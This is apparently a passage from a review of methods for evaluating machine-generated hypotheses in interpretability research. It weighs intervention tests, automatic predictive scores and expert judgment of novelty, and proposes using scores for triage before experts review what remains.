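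These certificates show that certain heads are enough to change the answer, but not what the heads compute. A head might look up the capital itself or pass along an answer from an earlier layer, and the intervention could succeed either way. Hu and colleagues give a comparable example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing also disturbed other circuits, which made the region seem more important to singing than it is.

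Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. For the capital-city head, an experimenter could check whether the answer is already present in earlier layers. If it is, that counts against the idea that the head looks it up.

### Triage or expert judgment

Supporters of automatic scores can appeal to a pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that several explanations can be acceptable if they help people predict or control the model. On this view, it is enough for a score to remove most of the bad hypotheses with little effort, even if it doesn't identify the one true mechanism. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) makes a related case for also scoring explanations written by people. A researcher might write a description to support a conclusion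 they had already reached, and a low score would show that the data don't support the description.

The opposing view is that a well-supported hypothesis may not be worth pursuing. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) warns that a statistically significant hypothesis can restate a known result or depend on a quirk of one dataset. It argues that predictive accuracy doesn't capture the standards experts use to decide which questions deserve more work. In the study, specialists therefore judged the novelty and clarity of hypotheses about persuasion and said whether they would recommend pursuing them.

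Some of this can be automated. A score measures one kind of novelty if its baseline includes the published explanations, and a language model can search for earlier work. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade hypotheses for impact, which included how much answering the question could help people understand or improve AI systems. They also measured how varied each system's ideas were, because a system can propose many good hypotheses about the same thing. Neither an information-gain score nor a grade for each hypothesis would detect this repetition.

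Expert judgment has its own problems. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) had one specialist rate hypotheses about a cancer dataset from 1 to 5 for novelty and quality, and acknowledges that no single standard exists. The lowest quality score goes to hypotheses that conflict with strong earlier evidence. This filters out many mistakes, but it would also reject a correct hypothesis that overturned an accepted result.

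The Diplomacy study is evidence against relying on expert approval or predictive scores alone. Experts liked summary hypotheses that mostly didn't help people predict, so their approval is a poor substitute for a predictive test. But keeping only the hypotheses with significant scores would have meant discarding 11 of the 14, which may have missed significance because the samples were too short to show the behavior. People's ratings of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses hardly depended on whether the search had looked for surprise, so measuring surprise can't replace judging importance.

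Using scores for triage is the better approach when the test suits the hypothesis and a mistaken rejection does little harm. Researchers can use the scores to eliminate explanations that predict badly, and experts can then spend their time deciding which of the rest matter. Hypotheses about long-range strategy or rare dangers need different tests, and experts should see some of them even if their scores are low.

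A laboratory could measure what experts add by having them choose 100 hypotheses from the same pool. It would then check these alongside 100 from the top of the ranking and 100 chosen at random. The checkers shouldn't know how each hypothesis was chosen. They should record whether each hypothesis was correct and, a year later, whether anyone had used it to predict a failure or change a model.
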